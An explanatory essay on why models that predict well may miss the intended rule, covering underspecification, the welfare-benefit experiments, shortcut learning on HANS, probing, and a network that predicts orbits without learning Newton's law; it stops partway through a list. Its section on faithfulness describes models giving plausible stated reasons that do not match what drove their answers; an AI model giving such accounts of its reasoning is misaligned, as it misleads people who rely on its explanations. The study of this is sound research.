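# Learning answers without reasons, and teaching learned models to state their reasons

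## What does a supervised learner learn, and what is a reason?

In supervised learning, engineers fit a model to examples that each pair an input with the desired answer, called a label. A spam filter is trained on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a program that reads X-rays is trained on images that doctors have labelled with a diagnosis. The examples usually don't explain why an answer is right, so a model can learn to answer well without learning the rule behind the answers. Researchers have studied this problem since at least the early 1990s. Language models, which are networks trained to continue a text, add to it because they will give a reason for almost any answer on request, and that reason may have little to do with how they arrived at the answer.

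### Cases, labels and loss

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) trained networks on decisions about who gets an invented benefit, which they took from a 1993 experiment. Men qualify from the age of 65, and applicants must also meet other conditions, such as having no more than £3,000 in savings.

Each past application is a case. The input $x$ is a row of facts about the applicant (age, sex, savings and so on), and the label $y$ is 1 if the office granted the benefit and 0 if it refused. The model is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A small network has hundreds of weights and a large language model has billions. In a neural network, the input passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the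 total. The units' outputs for a given input are the network's activations. The last unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the applicant qualifies.

A loss turns each answer into a penalty. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The average over a data set $D$, much as Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, write it, is

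$$\mathcal{R}(f_\theta, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(y,\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Training lowers this number. The standard procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight slightly would reduce the average, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many thousands of times. A model might just memorise its training cases, so engineers set some cases aside beforehand and test the model on those. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy.

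Each term of the sum contains a label and an output, but no information about how the model produced that output. The average would be the same for any other function that returns the same numbers as $f_\theta$ on the same cases. Held-out accuracy has the same limitation because it also only compares outputs with labels.

Language models start from the same formula, where $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next word or word fragment. Engineers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. To save computation, they may train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original model fixed. Many language models also write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer.

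### Why a low loss does not show that the model learned the rule

The argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards a model only for its outputs.
2. More than one rule can fit the same training cases.
3. More than one inner computation can carry out the same rule.

If all three hold, a low loss does not show that a model learned the intended rule, and it shows even less about how the model computes its answers.

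The formula shows that training rewards only outputs. But gradient descent adjusts the network's internal weights, so the path training takes still depends on how the network is built.

Strings of brackets show how two rules can fit the same cases. Suppose a network must accept "(())" and "()()" and reject "(((". One rule that fits is to accept any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. Another also requires every closing bracket to close one that is already open. The two rules disagree on "())(", which has equal counts but breaks the nesting rule, but a training set may contain no such string. In the experiments of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks trained on 200,000 sequences five times and were then tested on unseen strings that have equal counts but break the nesting rule. A network would reject all of these strings if it had learned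 nesting and accept them all if it had learned counting.

Ordinary held-out cases would not have exposed the difference, because they come from the same source as the training cases and share their coincidences. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training set-up underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. A procedure that selects only on that score picks among them arbitrarily. The team retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The retrained copies of each system performed about equally well on held-out cases but behaved differently on specially designed stress tests.

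D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which relying on the wrong clue improves a model's score. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. Underspecification is harder to notice because the right and wrong rules score equally well, so the problem doesn't show up in the score.

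Teney and colleagues produced such rivals on purpose. They trained several models to answer questions about photographs, and the models gave identical answers on most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image. They had to add a penalty to make the models differ, so the result proves that such rivals exist but gives little evidence about how often ordinary training produces one or another.

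The premise about inner computations goes further, since it applies even to a model that has the right rule. Much work on explaining models assumed the opposite, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this assumption as common in the field, without endorsing it.

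*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that networks with the same behavior can work differently inside. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of chosen units with those produced by a different input, and looked for the smallest set of units that would switch the network's answer to the one for that other input more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may still use the same method, spread over more units in some than in others. The paper gives stronger evidence by comparing a network with loops to a simple chain without loops. The two had the same relation between input and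 output at the moment of reading, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that moment could distinguish them. Recording a single unit inside distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Inspecting a network's inner workings does not always reveal which algorithm it learned, either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested just two candidate algorithms against the network's inner workings, and both matched perfectly by the field's standards.

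### What might favour the true rule anyway

One reply is that the architecture, the training method and the choice of training cases all make some of the models that fit those cases more likely than others, and they may favour the true rule.

Neural networks can approximate almost any function, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that histograms can too, so flexibility alone doesn't support the reply. The reply depends on neural networks having an inductive bias, a tendency to end up with some functions rather than others that fit equally well. There is decent evidence that they have one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work in which networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions, with the probability of a function falling roughly exponentially as its complexity rises.

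However, a simpler rule is not always the correct one. Counting brackets is simpler than checking that they nest, so a bias towards simplicity would favour the wrong rule in that experiment. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the bias of standard networks is suboptimal, which is consistent with a theorem that no inductive bias is useful everywhere. The newer accounts of simplicity also lack a proof that it leads to good performance on new cases. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical learning theory had such a proof, but it defined simplicity for whole classes of models, while the newer accounts define it for individual models.

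The training method matters too. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) keeps the architecture fixed and varies the method for updating the weights, on the view that this method partly determines which behaviour a network acquires. Luck also plays a part. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports three runs of one generative network on a task with an odd-or-even rule. Two runs acquired the rule after about 100,000 steps, while the third fell short and memorised more of its training data. On an easier version of the task, the runs closely agreed. The bias seems reliable when the rule is easy but erratic near the limit of what the network can learn.

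The remaining factor is coverage, meaning which cases the training set includes. Steging and colleagues found that better-chosen training cases improved the rule their networks learned. If the training set contains every possible case and the model fits it perfectly, only one rule is possible. But as they note, anyone who had all the cases could use a lookup table. A lookup table can give every correct answer without performing the intended computation.

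The reply partly succeeds. It turns a gap in logic into a question of probability, and the probability may be high under favourable conditions. We can find out which rule a particular network has learned by testing it on cases where the rival rules disagree.

### Three things that people call the reason

A man of 63 applies for the benefit, and the office's model correctly rejects his application. "The reason" for the rejection could mean any of three things.

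The *domain reason* is the rule or fact in the subject matter that makes the answer correct. Here it is the rule that men qualify from age 65. Steging and colleagues use "rationale" for much the same thing, a knowledge structure that can justify the decision.

The *driver* is whatever in the input or the network caused the output. Suppose the man also has £4,000 in savings, and the model has learned the savings limit but nothing about age. The driver of its refusal is the £4,000. A model can easily be right this way, because refused applicants often fail several conditions at once.

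The *stated reason* is the explanation the model gives. Suppose the office uses a language model to write its letters, and the model writes in the man's letter that he is under 65.

Everything in the letter is true and the decision is lawful, but his age played no part in the decision. A useful counterfactual (a changed version of the input) lowers his savings to £1,000 and leaves his age at 63. He is still legally ineligible, but the model now approves payment. Raising his age to 66 instead would not reveal the problem, because his savings would still disqualify him.

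Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, draw a similar distinction using a triangle whose corners are the network, people's interpretation of it, and reality. Accuracy connects the network to reality, faithfulness connects the network to the interpretation, and correctness connects the interpretation to reality. The letter to the applicant fails on faithfulness.

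### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and a plausible one as one that people find convincing. The two come apart in both directions:

| Driver of the refusal | Stated reason | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings above £3,000 | "You are under 65." | No | Yes |
| Savings above £3,000 | "Your savings exceed £3,000." | Yes | Yes |
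| The office that sent the form | "Your form came from the northern office." | Yes | No |

The explanation about the northern office would be alarming, but it would also be the most useful of the three to anyone checking the system. Whether an explanation is faithful does not depend on whether it is a good argument for the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu against confusing the two.

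Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would trust it when he or she should not. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. A reader's approval therefore measures only plausibility.

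Training also favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. When engineers fine-tune a language model on explanations that people wrote, the human explanation is the label $y$, and the loss compares the model's text with it. The loss doesn't measure whether the text matches what drove the model's answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train language models creates this bias towards plausibility.

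Few explanations are perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify. If a model weighed savings heavily and age slightly, a letter that mentioned only savings would be mostly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes that view. It adds that a test of an explanation must be able to refute it, which means intervening on the model and comparing what it does with what the explanation implies it would do.

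### Having a reason

Philosophers have a more demanding idea of what it is to have a reason. In his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars considers someone who reliably says "This is green" when looking at something green in normal conditions. A thermometer is reliable in the same way. Sellars argues that the remark expresses knowledge only if the speaker also knows that such remarks are a reliable sign of green things, and so can back it up. For him, calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

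This looks circular, because a speaker would seem to need to know about past observations before making a first one. Sellars answers that the speaker must know *now* that the earlier remarks matched green things, but need not have known it at the time. A learner can therefore begin by responding without knowledge, as a thermometer does, and come to know later. If Sellars is right, starting with only cases and labels does not by itself rule out a network's having reasons later.

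Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, describes a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things. The parrot sorts its surroundings correctly, but a lump of iron also sorts its surroundings, by rusting in some places and not in others. The parrot doesn't grasp that "That's red" follows from "That's scarlet", rules out "That's green" and implies "That's coloured". For Brandom, having the concept means knowing in practice how to use such connections. A person who makes a claim also takes on what Brandom (2018) calls a commitment, and the person's entitlement to it is always open to question.

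Together, these ideas imply that holding a reason means drawing consequences from it, defending it and revising it when it proves wrong. A clerk who holds the age rule as a reason can work out that the 63-year-old man will pass the age test in two years. The clerk can point to the regulation if challenged. If parliament raises the age to 67, the clerk updates both the rule and the forecast.

Language models fall somewhere between the parrot and the clerk, and philosophers disagree about where. Unlike a parrot, they readily produce the sentence "red things are coloured". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that they only supply candidate moves in the exchange of reasons, while humans decide what standing those moves have. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that text-only models may fit a version of Brandom's theory in which inferences between sentences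 are enough for meaning, though not the version Brandom accepts, which also counts links to perception and action.

This stronger notion is separate from faithfulness. A thermostat with a display reading "Heating on: below 60 degrees" gives a faithful explanation but holds no reasons. A clerk may understand and defend the age rule but still turn the man away out of dislike, in which case citing the rule would be an unfaithful explanation.

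Experiments on AI models mostly test faithfulness. Researchers edit an input to see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies, or plant a hint in a question and check whether the explanation mentions using it. They also train models to report how heavily they weigh each fact. A model could pass all of these tests the way the thermostat does. Other experiments come closer to what Sellars and Brandom had in mind. Some test whether a model that learned a rule only from examples can state it and then use it on unfamiliar problems. Others test whether learning to give reasons changes the answers themselves. The best way to test revision is to correct a model's reason and check whether the conclusions based on it also change.

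## Can a model be right on nearly every case and still miss the rule?

A network can decide about 99% of cases correctly even though two of the six conditions that determine the correct decision have almost no effect on its answers. Bench-Capon found this in *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993) with the welfare benefit described above, and Steging and colleagues found it again with newer software and more data.

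Many people in legal computing at the time hoped that a network could learn a legal concept from decided cases, which would spare experts the work of analysing it. Bench-Capon was testing that hope, and he invented the benefit so that he would know the rule in advance. With real case law, nobody could have been certain whether the network had found the right rule.

### The benefit and its six conditions

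The benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet all six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Random applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Age | At least 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | 38% |
| Contributions | Paid in at least four of the last five years | 19% |
| Marriage | Married to the patient | 50% |
| Residence | Not absent from the UK | 50% |
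| Savings | No more than £3,000 | 30% |
| Distance | Lives under 50 miles away if the patient is staying in hospital, 50 miles or more if the patient is an out-patient | 50% |

The last column follows from the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, such as ages from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The conditions use 12 facts about each applicant. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant facts to test whether noise would hurt the networks' performance, and they made little difference.

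Half of his 2,400 training cases were eligible. To make a refused case, his program picked one condition, chose values that failed it, and filled in everything else at random. Random applicants fail most of the conditions, so the refused cases failed about four of the six on average. Steging and colleagues call this type A data, though "mixed-failure data" is easier to remember.

Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output). The networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% on new cases of the same sort. He then tested the effect of age alone, using applicants who met the other five conditions and varying their ages from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. In the networks with one and two hidden layers it stayed close to 1 throughout, so even small children qualified.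 The network with three hidden layers, which had the lowest score, did respond to age, but it accepted people far too young and set the age thresholds for women and men 15 years apart instead of five. None of the three networks responded to distance.

### Why two missing conditions cost so little

Because most refused applicants fail several conditions, a network can correctly refuse someone who is too young without using age.

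Bench-Capon estimated how a network would score if it learned only four of the six conditions, assuming that a random applicant fails each condition half the time. Of his 1,200 refused cases, 800 were built to fail on contributions, marriage, residence or savings, and a network that had learned those four conditions would refuse them all. It would also refuse most of the 400 built to fail on age or distance, because each of the four conditions would exclude half of the cases left by the one before. That would leave 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, a score of 98.95%, which is very close to what his networks achieved.

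The 2021 data allow a more exact calculation, which neither paper gives. The probability that a random applicant passes all four of the known conditions is

$$\frac{6}{32}\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2}\times 0.3 \approx 0.014$$

The first factor is 6/32 because six of the 32 possible contribution records have at least four payments. A classifier that ignores age and distance but applies the other four conditions perfectly is wrong only when a case built to fail on age or distance happens to pass those four. This happens in about 1.4% of the 400 such cases, or roughly six of all 2,400 cases, so the classifier scores about 99.8%.

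Only those six of the 2,400 cases would add to the classifier's training error for ignoring age and distance, so learning about either would reduce that error very little. A network might even use the 52 noise features to memorise the six exceptions.

Bench-Capon also built a set in which every refused applicant fails exactly one condition. Steging and colleagues call it type B, and this report calls it "single-failure data". The same classifier gets all 400 of the age and distance cases in this set wrong, and its score falls to about 83%. Bench-Capon's networks scored only between 72% and 77%, so they can't have learned the other four conditions perfectly either.

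### The replication

Steging and colleagues generated the data, trained the networks and tested them 50 times over. They also repeated the experiment with 50,000 training cases, in case the original result had come from a shortage of data. To isolate a condition, they built test sets of 40,000 cases in which every applicant met the other five. Their average scores for the network with one hidden layer were:

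| Training cases | Mixed-failure test | Single-failure test | Age isolated | Distance isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed-failure | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 50,000 mixed-failure | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The first row repeats the 1993 result. Half the applicants in the distance test are eligible, so a network that accepts everyone scores 50%, and these networks scored almost exactly that. In the age test only 42.5% are eligible, so accepting everyone would score 42.5%. The networks scored 52%, so age had a slight effect, but refusing everyone would have scored 57.5%.

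More data of the same kind helped only partly. The networks trained on 50,000 mixed-failure cases scored 99.8% on the mixed-failure test and between 81% and 83% on the single-failure test. They had learned something about age and distance, since they scored between 60% and 67% on the isolated conditions, even though their single-failure score matched that of the classifier that ignores both. They could learn this much because a set of 50,000 contains about 117 of the informative cases instead of six. If they had handled the other four conditions perfectly, this partial learning should have raised their single-failure score to about 88% or 89%. The lower score suggests that they also made mistakes on those four.

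Training on data in which each failing case fails only one condition fixed most of the problem. In a set of 2,400 cases, 200 fail on age alone and 200 on distance alone, so a network that ignores either condition loses more than eight percentage points of training accuracy. After training on 50,000 cases of this kind, the network's output changed at age 60 for women and 65 for men, as it should.

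An engineer who looked only at the ordinary score would have chosen the wrong network. Of the networks trained on 2,400 cases, the one trained on mixed failures scored almost three points higher on the mixed-failure test but did no better than chance on distance. As Bench-Capon wrote of his own networks, "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

The networks could learn the two conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the noise and the other four conditions, networks with two or three hidden layers scored at least 98% on both isolated tests, even after training on mixed failures. With only two conditions, half the cases that fail on age still pass on distance, so ignoring age would lower accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

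### The same fault with a real law

The benefit is fictional, and its random applicants include five-year-olds who claim to be married. Steging and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the Dutch civil code's rules on when someone must pay for damage they caused. They reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. The person must pay in 112 of them.

One condition is that the act can be imputed to the person, for which any of three grounds is enough. After training on 500 cases, the networks scored about 98–99% on an ordinary test. The researchers then isolated imputability in a set of 128 cases. In 16 of these, none of the three grounds was present, so the correct output was 0, but the outputs of the networks with three hidden layers averaged 0.875.

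That figure seems inconsistent with the 91–94% accuracy that the paper reports for the same test. The networks were right on the other 112 cases, or 87.5% of the set, so the reported accuracy implies mistakes on between half and three-quarters of the 16. Whichever figure is correct, the networks often predicted a duty to pay where the law imposed none.

The cause seems to be the same as before. A classifier that ignored imputability would be wrong on only 16 of the 912 cases with no duty to pay. The ordinary test contains equal numbers of cases with and without a duty, so this classifier would score about 99.1%, slightly better than the networks did. In training, it would have been wrong on only about four of the 500 cases.

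When the training set covered all 1,024 possible cases, the networks with one and two hidden layers scored 100% on every test, and the network with three came within half a percentage point. Full coverage excludes every rival rule, but it is practical only for small problems. The 12 facts relevant to the benefit can combine in about 52 billion ways.

### Who can write the test?

Steging and colleagues derived a general method from these experiments. They first measure the model's ordinary accuracy and continue only if it is high enough. Someone who knows the subject then designs test sets that each isolate one part of the rule. Finally, they compare the model's outputs on those sets with the outputs the rule requires. The method works for any kind of model because it needs only inputs and outputs.

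However, someone has to know that age matters before they can isolate it. Bench-Capon saw this as the main lesson of his experiment. Without prior knowledge of the benefit, he would have had no reason to suspect that the rule had more than the four conditions his networks had found. Building single-failure training data takes the same knowledge, since the program that generates the data must include every condition to break just one.

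He tried to find the important facts without assuming the rule. He trained a network in reverse, with the decision as its input and the 64 facts as its outputs, and looked for facts whose output moved away from 0.5. Marriage and residence stood out clearly, but two of the noise features ranked above sex, and the outputs for distance and type of patient hardly moved. Neither of those last two facts is very informative by itself, because an applicant at any distance can qualify with the right type of patient. Examining a network's inner computation might also reveal which facts matter, but he couldn't tell from the raw weights that sex mattered more than some of the noise.

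Someone who knew the whole rule would not need the network, but people more often know only part of it, which is enough to write some tests. A lawyer may be unable to write down everything that makes an act negligent and still be certain that a particular fact has to count. An isolating test can check whether the model counts that fact, but it can't reveal a condition that nobody has thought of, so a model that passes every test may still be missing part of the rule.

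How much this matters in practice depends on what real cases look like. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly apply for benefits they have some chance of getting, so real refusals would tend to involve one or two failed conditions and near misses. Real data would then resemble the single-failure set. He didn't think the argument was conclusive, because it depends on applicants roughly understanding the rules. It's also impossible to check which kind of data you have if nobody knows the conditions.

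Researchers still repair training data in much the same way. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies networks that judge whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The researchers turned unprovable problems into provable ones by adding a single rule that completed a proof, and removed another rule to keep the balance. The paired problems look almost alike but have opposite labels, so superficial features predict the answer much less well. The paper warns that networks may still exploit more complicated regularities. This repair also relies on prior knowledge, in this case of what counts as a proof.

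### Word overlap as a shortcut

The benefit networks left out some of the rule's conditions. A model can also rely on a feature that isn't part of the rule but usually accompanies the right answer. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes it as well documented.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives a classic example. It studied models that read two sentences and predict whether the first implies the second. The models were trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written and labelled by crowd workers. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models answered yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. In the training data, 2,158 pairs fitted this rule and only 261 broke it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model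 could get those right with another shortcut.

The researchers then wrote a test, HANS, on which overlap gives the wrong answer half the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same. They tested four models that did well on ordinary MNLI cases, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four were almost always right when overlap gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong one, they mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped the subject and object.

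Other research had shown that BERT could handle grammar that depends on telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data. Training on added examples like those in HANS reduced the problem, much as adding single-failure cases had helped with the benefit. Chance also played a part, as *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reported that models with similar scores on the ordinary test varied widely in how they generalised.

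BERT still has this fault when trained in the ordinary way. In *UNMASK* (2026), its accuracy averaged 9.5% over three runs on the pairs where word overlap misleads. The best of several methods for suppressing shortcuts raised this to 55%, though results varied widely between runs. Another possible remedy is to train the model on explanations as well as labels.

### Do large language models still use shortcuts?

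Large language models usually take such a test without special training for it, so their results on HANS are harder to interpret. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion weights that scored 51.6% with no worked examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%. A model that followed word overlap would score about 50%, but so would one that guessed or always gave the same answer, so we can't tell from a score near 50% why a model did badly.

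More recent models provide better evidence. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can read a paragraph of premises and decide if a statement is true, false or uncertain. The paper reports a shortcut in its own test, because true and false statements repeat material from the paragraph, while uncertain ones come from elsewhere and share few of its words. A crude rule that looks for shared words and for negating phrases scored 71.8% without any reasoning, beating six of the ten language models tested.

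Chen and colleagues then rescored everyone on just the questions that the crude rule gets wrong:

| | All questions | Questions where the crude rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 66.2% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 77.8% |

Every model did worse on these questions, but GPT-5.5, the strongest, lost only 5.6 points and can't have been relying on the shortcut for most of its answers. The drops don't prove that the other models used word overlap, because the questions could be harder for some other reason. People did slightly better on these questions, which is evidence against that explanation, but the sample was 18 people who answered seven questions each.

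In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) instead deleted words from pairs of sentences. If a model can still judge a pair after every noun is removed, it must be using something other than the full meaning. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. On a task with three possible answers, for example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 73% has kept about 70% of its advantage.

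The models that answered directly each kept 36–72% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers set out to fool strong models. The difference may arise because MNLI contains cues that survive the deletion, such as "not" and "never" in pairs of contradictory sentences, or because the models were trained on MNLI and memorized the answers.

To decide between the two, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs from text that had appeared after the models' training. Some imitated the style of MNLI, and others avoided its best-known cues. After the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the imitations (50–75%) than on the pairs without cues (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their advantage on the pairs without cues. Memory can't explain this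 pattern, because none of the models had seen the pairs. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the pairs without cues were also longer and a single volunteer had checked most of them.

With no words deleted, the same models scored between 93% and 98% on the pairs without cues, so they could evidently draw the inference when no known shortcut was available. The deletion experiment also makes a model judge from fragments, and a person given the same fragments might well guess from a leftover "not" too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models can use these cues, but weaker evidence that they depend on them when they see the whole sentence.

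Further training can also give a capable model a new shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used rewards to train a language model that could search the web or run code. The factual questions, where searching was useful, were planted with a meaningless tag that looked like a web index. When the tag later appeared in maths problems, the model searched far more often, although searching was no use there. A tag that suggested code, planted in the maths problems during training, had almost no such effect on factual questions. The model had improved steadily on the factual questions during training and hardly at all on the maths, which suggests that it picks up shortcuts mainly on tasks where training is changing its behaviour.

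## Does a network that predicts well contain the rule?

Tests with isolated conditions look only at a model's answers. Researchers can also look for the rule inside the network, but the claim that a network "contains" a rule can mean at least three things. Take age in the benefit example:

- Age is *decodable* if someone can work out an applicant's age from the network's activations.
- The network *uses* age if changing the activations that carry it changes the decision.
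- The network *relies on age in new learning* if it draws on age when engineers train it on a few examples of a related question.

A network can encode a variable that barely affects its decision. Bench-Capon's networks received age as an input, so their first hidden layers may well have encoded it, but in two of the three networks age had almost no effect on the decision.

### A test for each claim

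To find out whether a quantity is decodable, researchers keep the network fixed and train a probe, a small model that takes the network's activations as input and predicts the quantity. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, $\hat{s} = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $W$ and $b$ are learned in training. A more powerful probe can find information that a linear one misses, as *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains. But it may also learn to calculate the quantity itself, in which case its success is no evidence about the network. Even a linear probe shows only that the information is present. Many quantities may be decodable from the same activations, and probing doesn't show which of them affect the output.

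To test whether the network uses the quantity, researchers can intervene by replacing activations, as He and colleagues did with their odd-or-even networks, or by removing them, which is called ablation.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe to test new learning. The method trains the whole network further, although "probe" usually means a test that leaves the network fixed. The simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions. A network reads a sequence of moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict the next one. The walker's current position is the state, meaning everything about the past that matters for the future.

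The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. A network that keeps track of position should give the same answer for any two sequences that end in the same place, and should often give different answers for sequences that end in different places. If $\hat{m}_D$ is the network after fine-tuning on data set $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ leads to, the two scores are

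$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always predicted a legal move on the five-position line but scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

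### Accurate orbits and nonsensical gravity

Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from their elliptical shape decades before Newton explained them with a force. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn that force.

They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each with its own symbol, so a position became a pair of symbols. A transformer with 109 million weights then learned to predict the next position. On held-out orbits, its $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from repeating the last known position.

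Under Newton's laws, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of this state and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

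They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, which Newton's law gives as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as labels, it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems to predict only the size of the force. They made this fairly easy by including two labelled points from every test system. The masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. Finally, they ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the network's predictions:

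| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five don't even include the distance $r$. The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

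Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test set. The formulas probably differ because no short formula fitted well and the search returned a different poor one each time. They still support the weaker conclusion that the network had not learned an inverse-square law, because the search would have found one easily if it had.

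Results for the board game Othello were more mixed. Networks trained on 20 million games chose legal moves more than 99% of the time but did poorly on the inductive bias probe. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the boards they got wrong often allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones, so the networks seem to have learned just enough about the board to predict the next move. The original training still helped with questions about the board. After fine-tuning, a transformer trained on games identified which colour had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

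### Why Newton's law did not appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the network and its inputs. They made three changes:

1. **Continuous coordinates.** Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random internal code, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these codes only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. A network that can't measure distance accurately can't calculate gravity either. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers.
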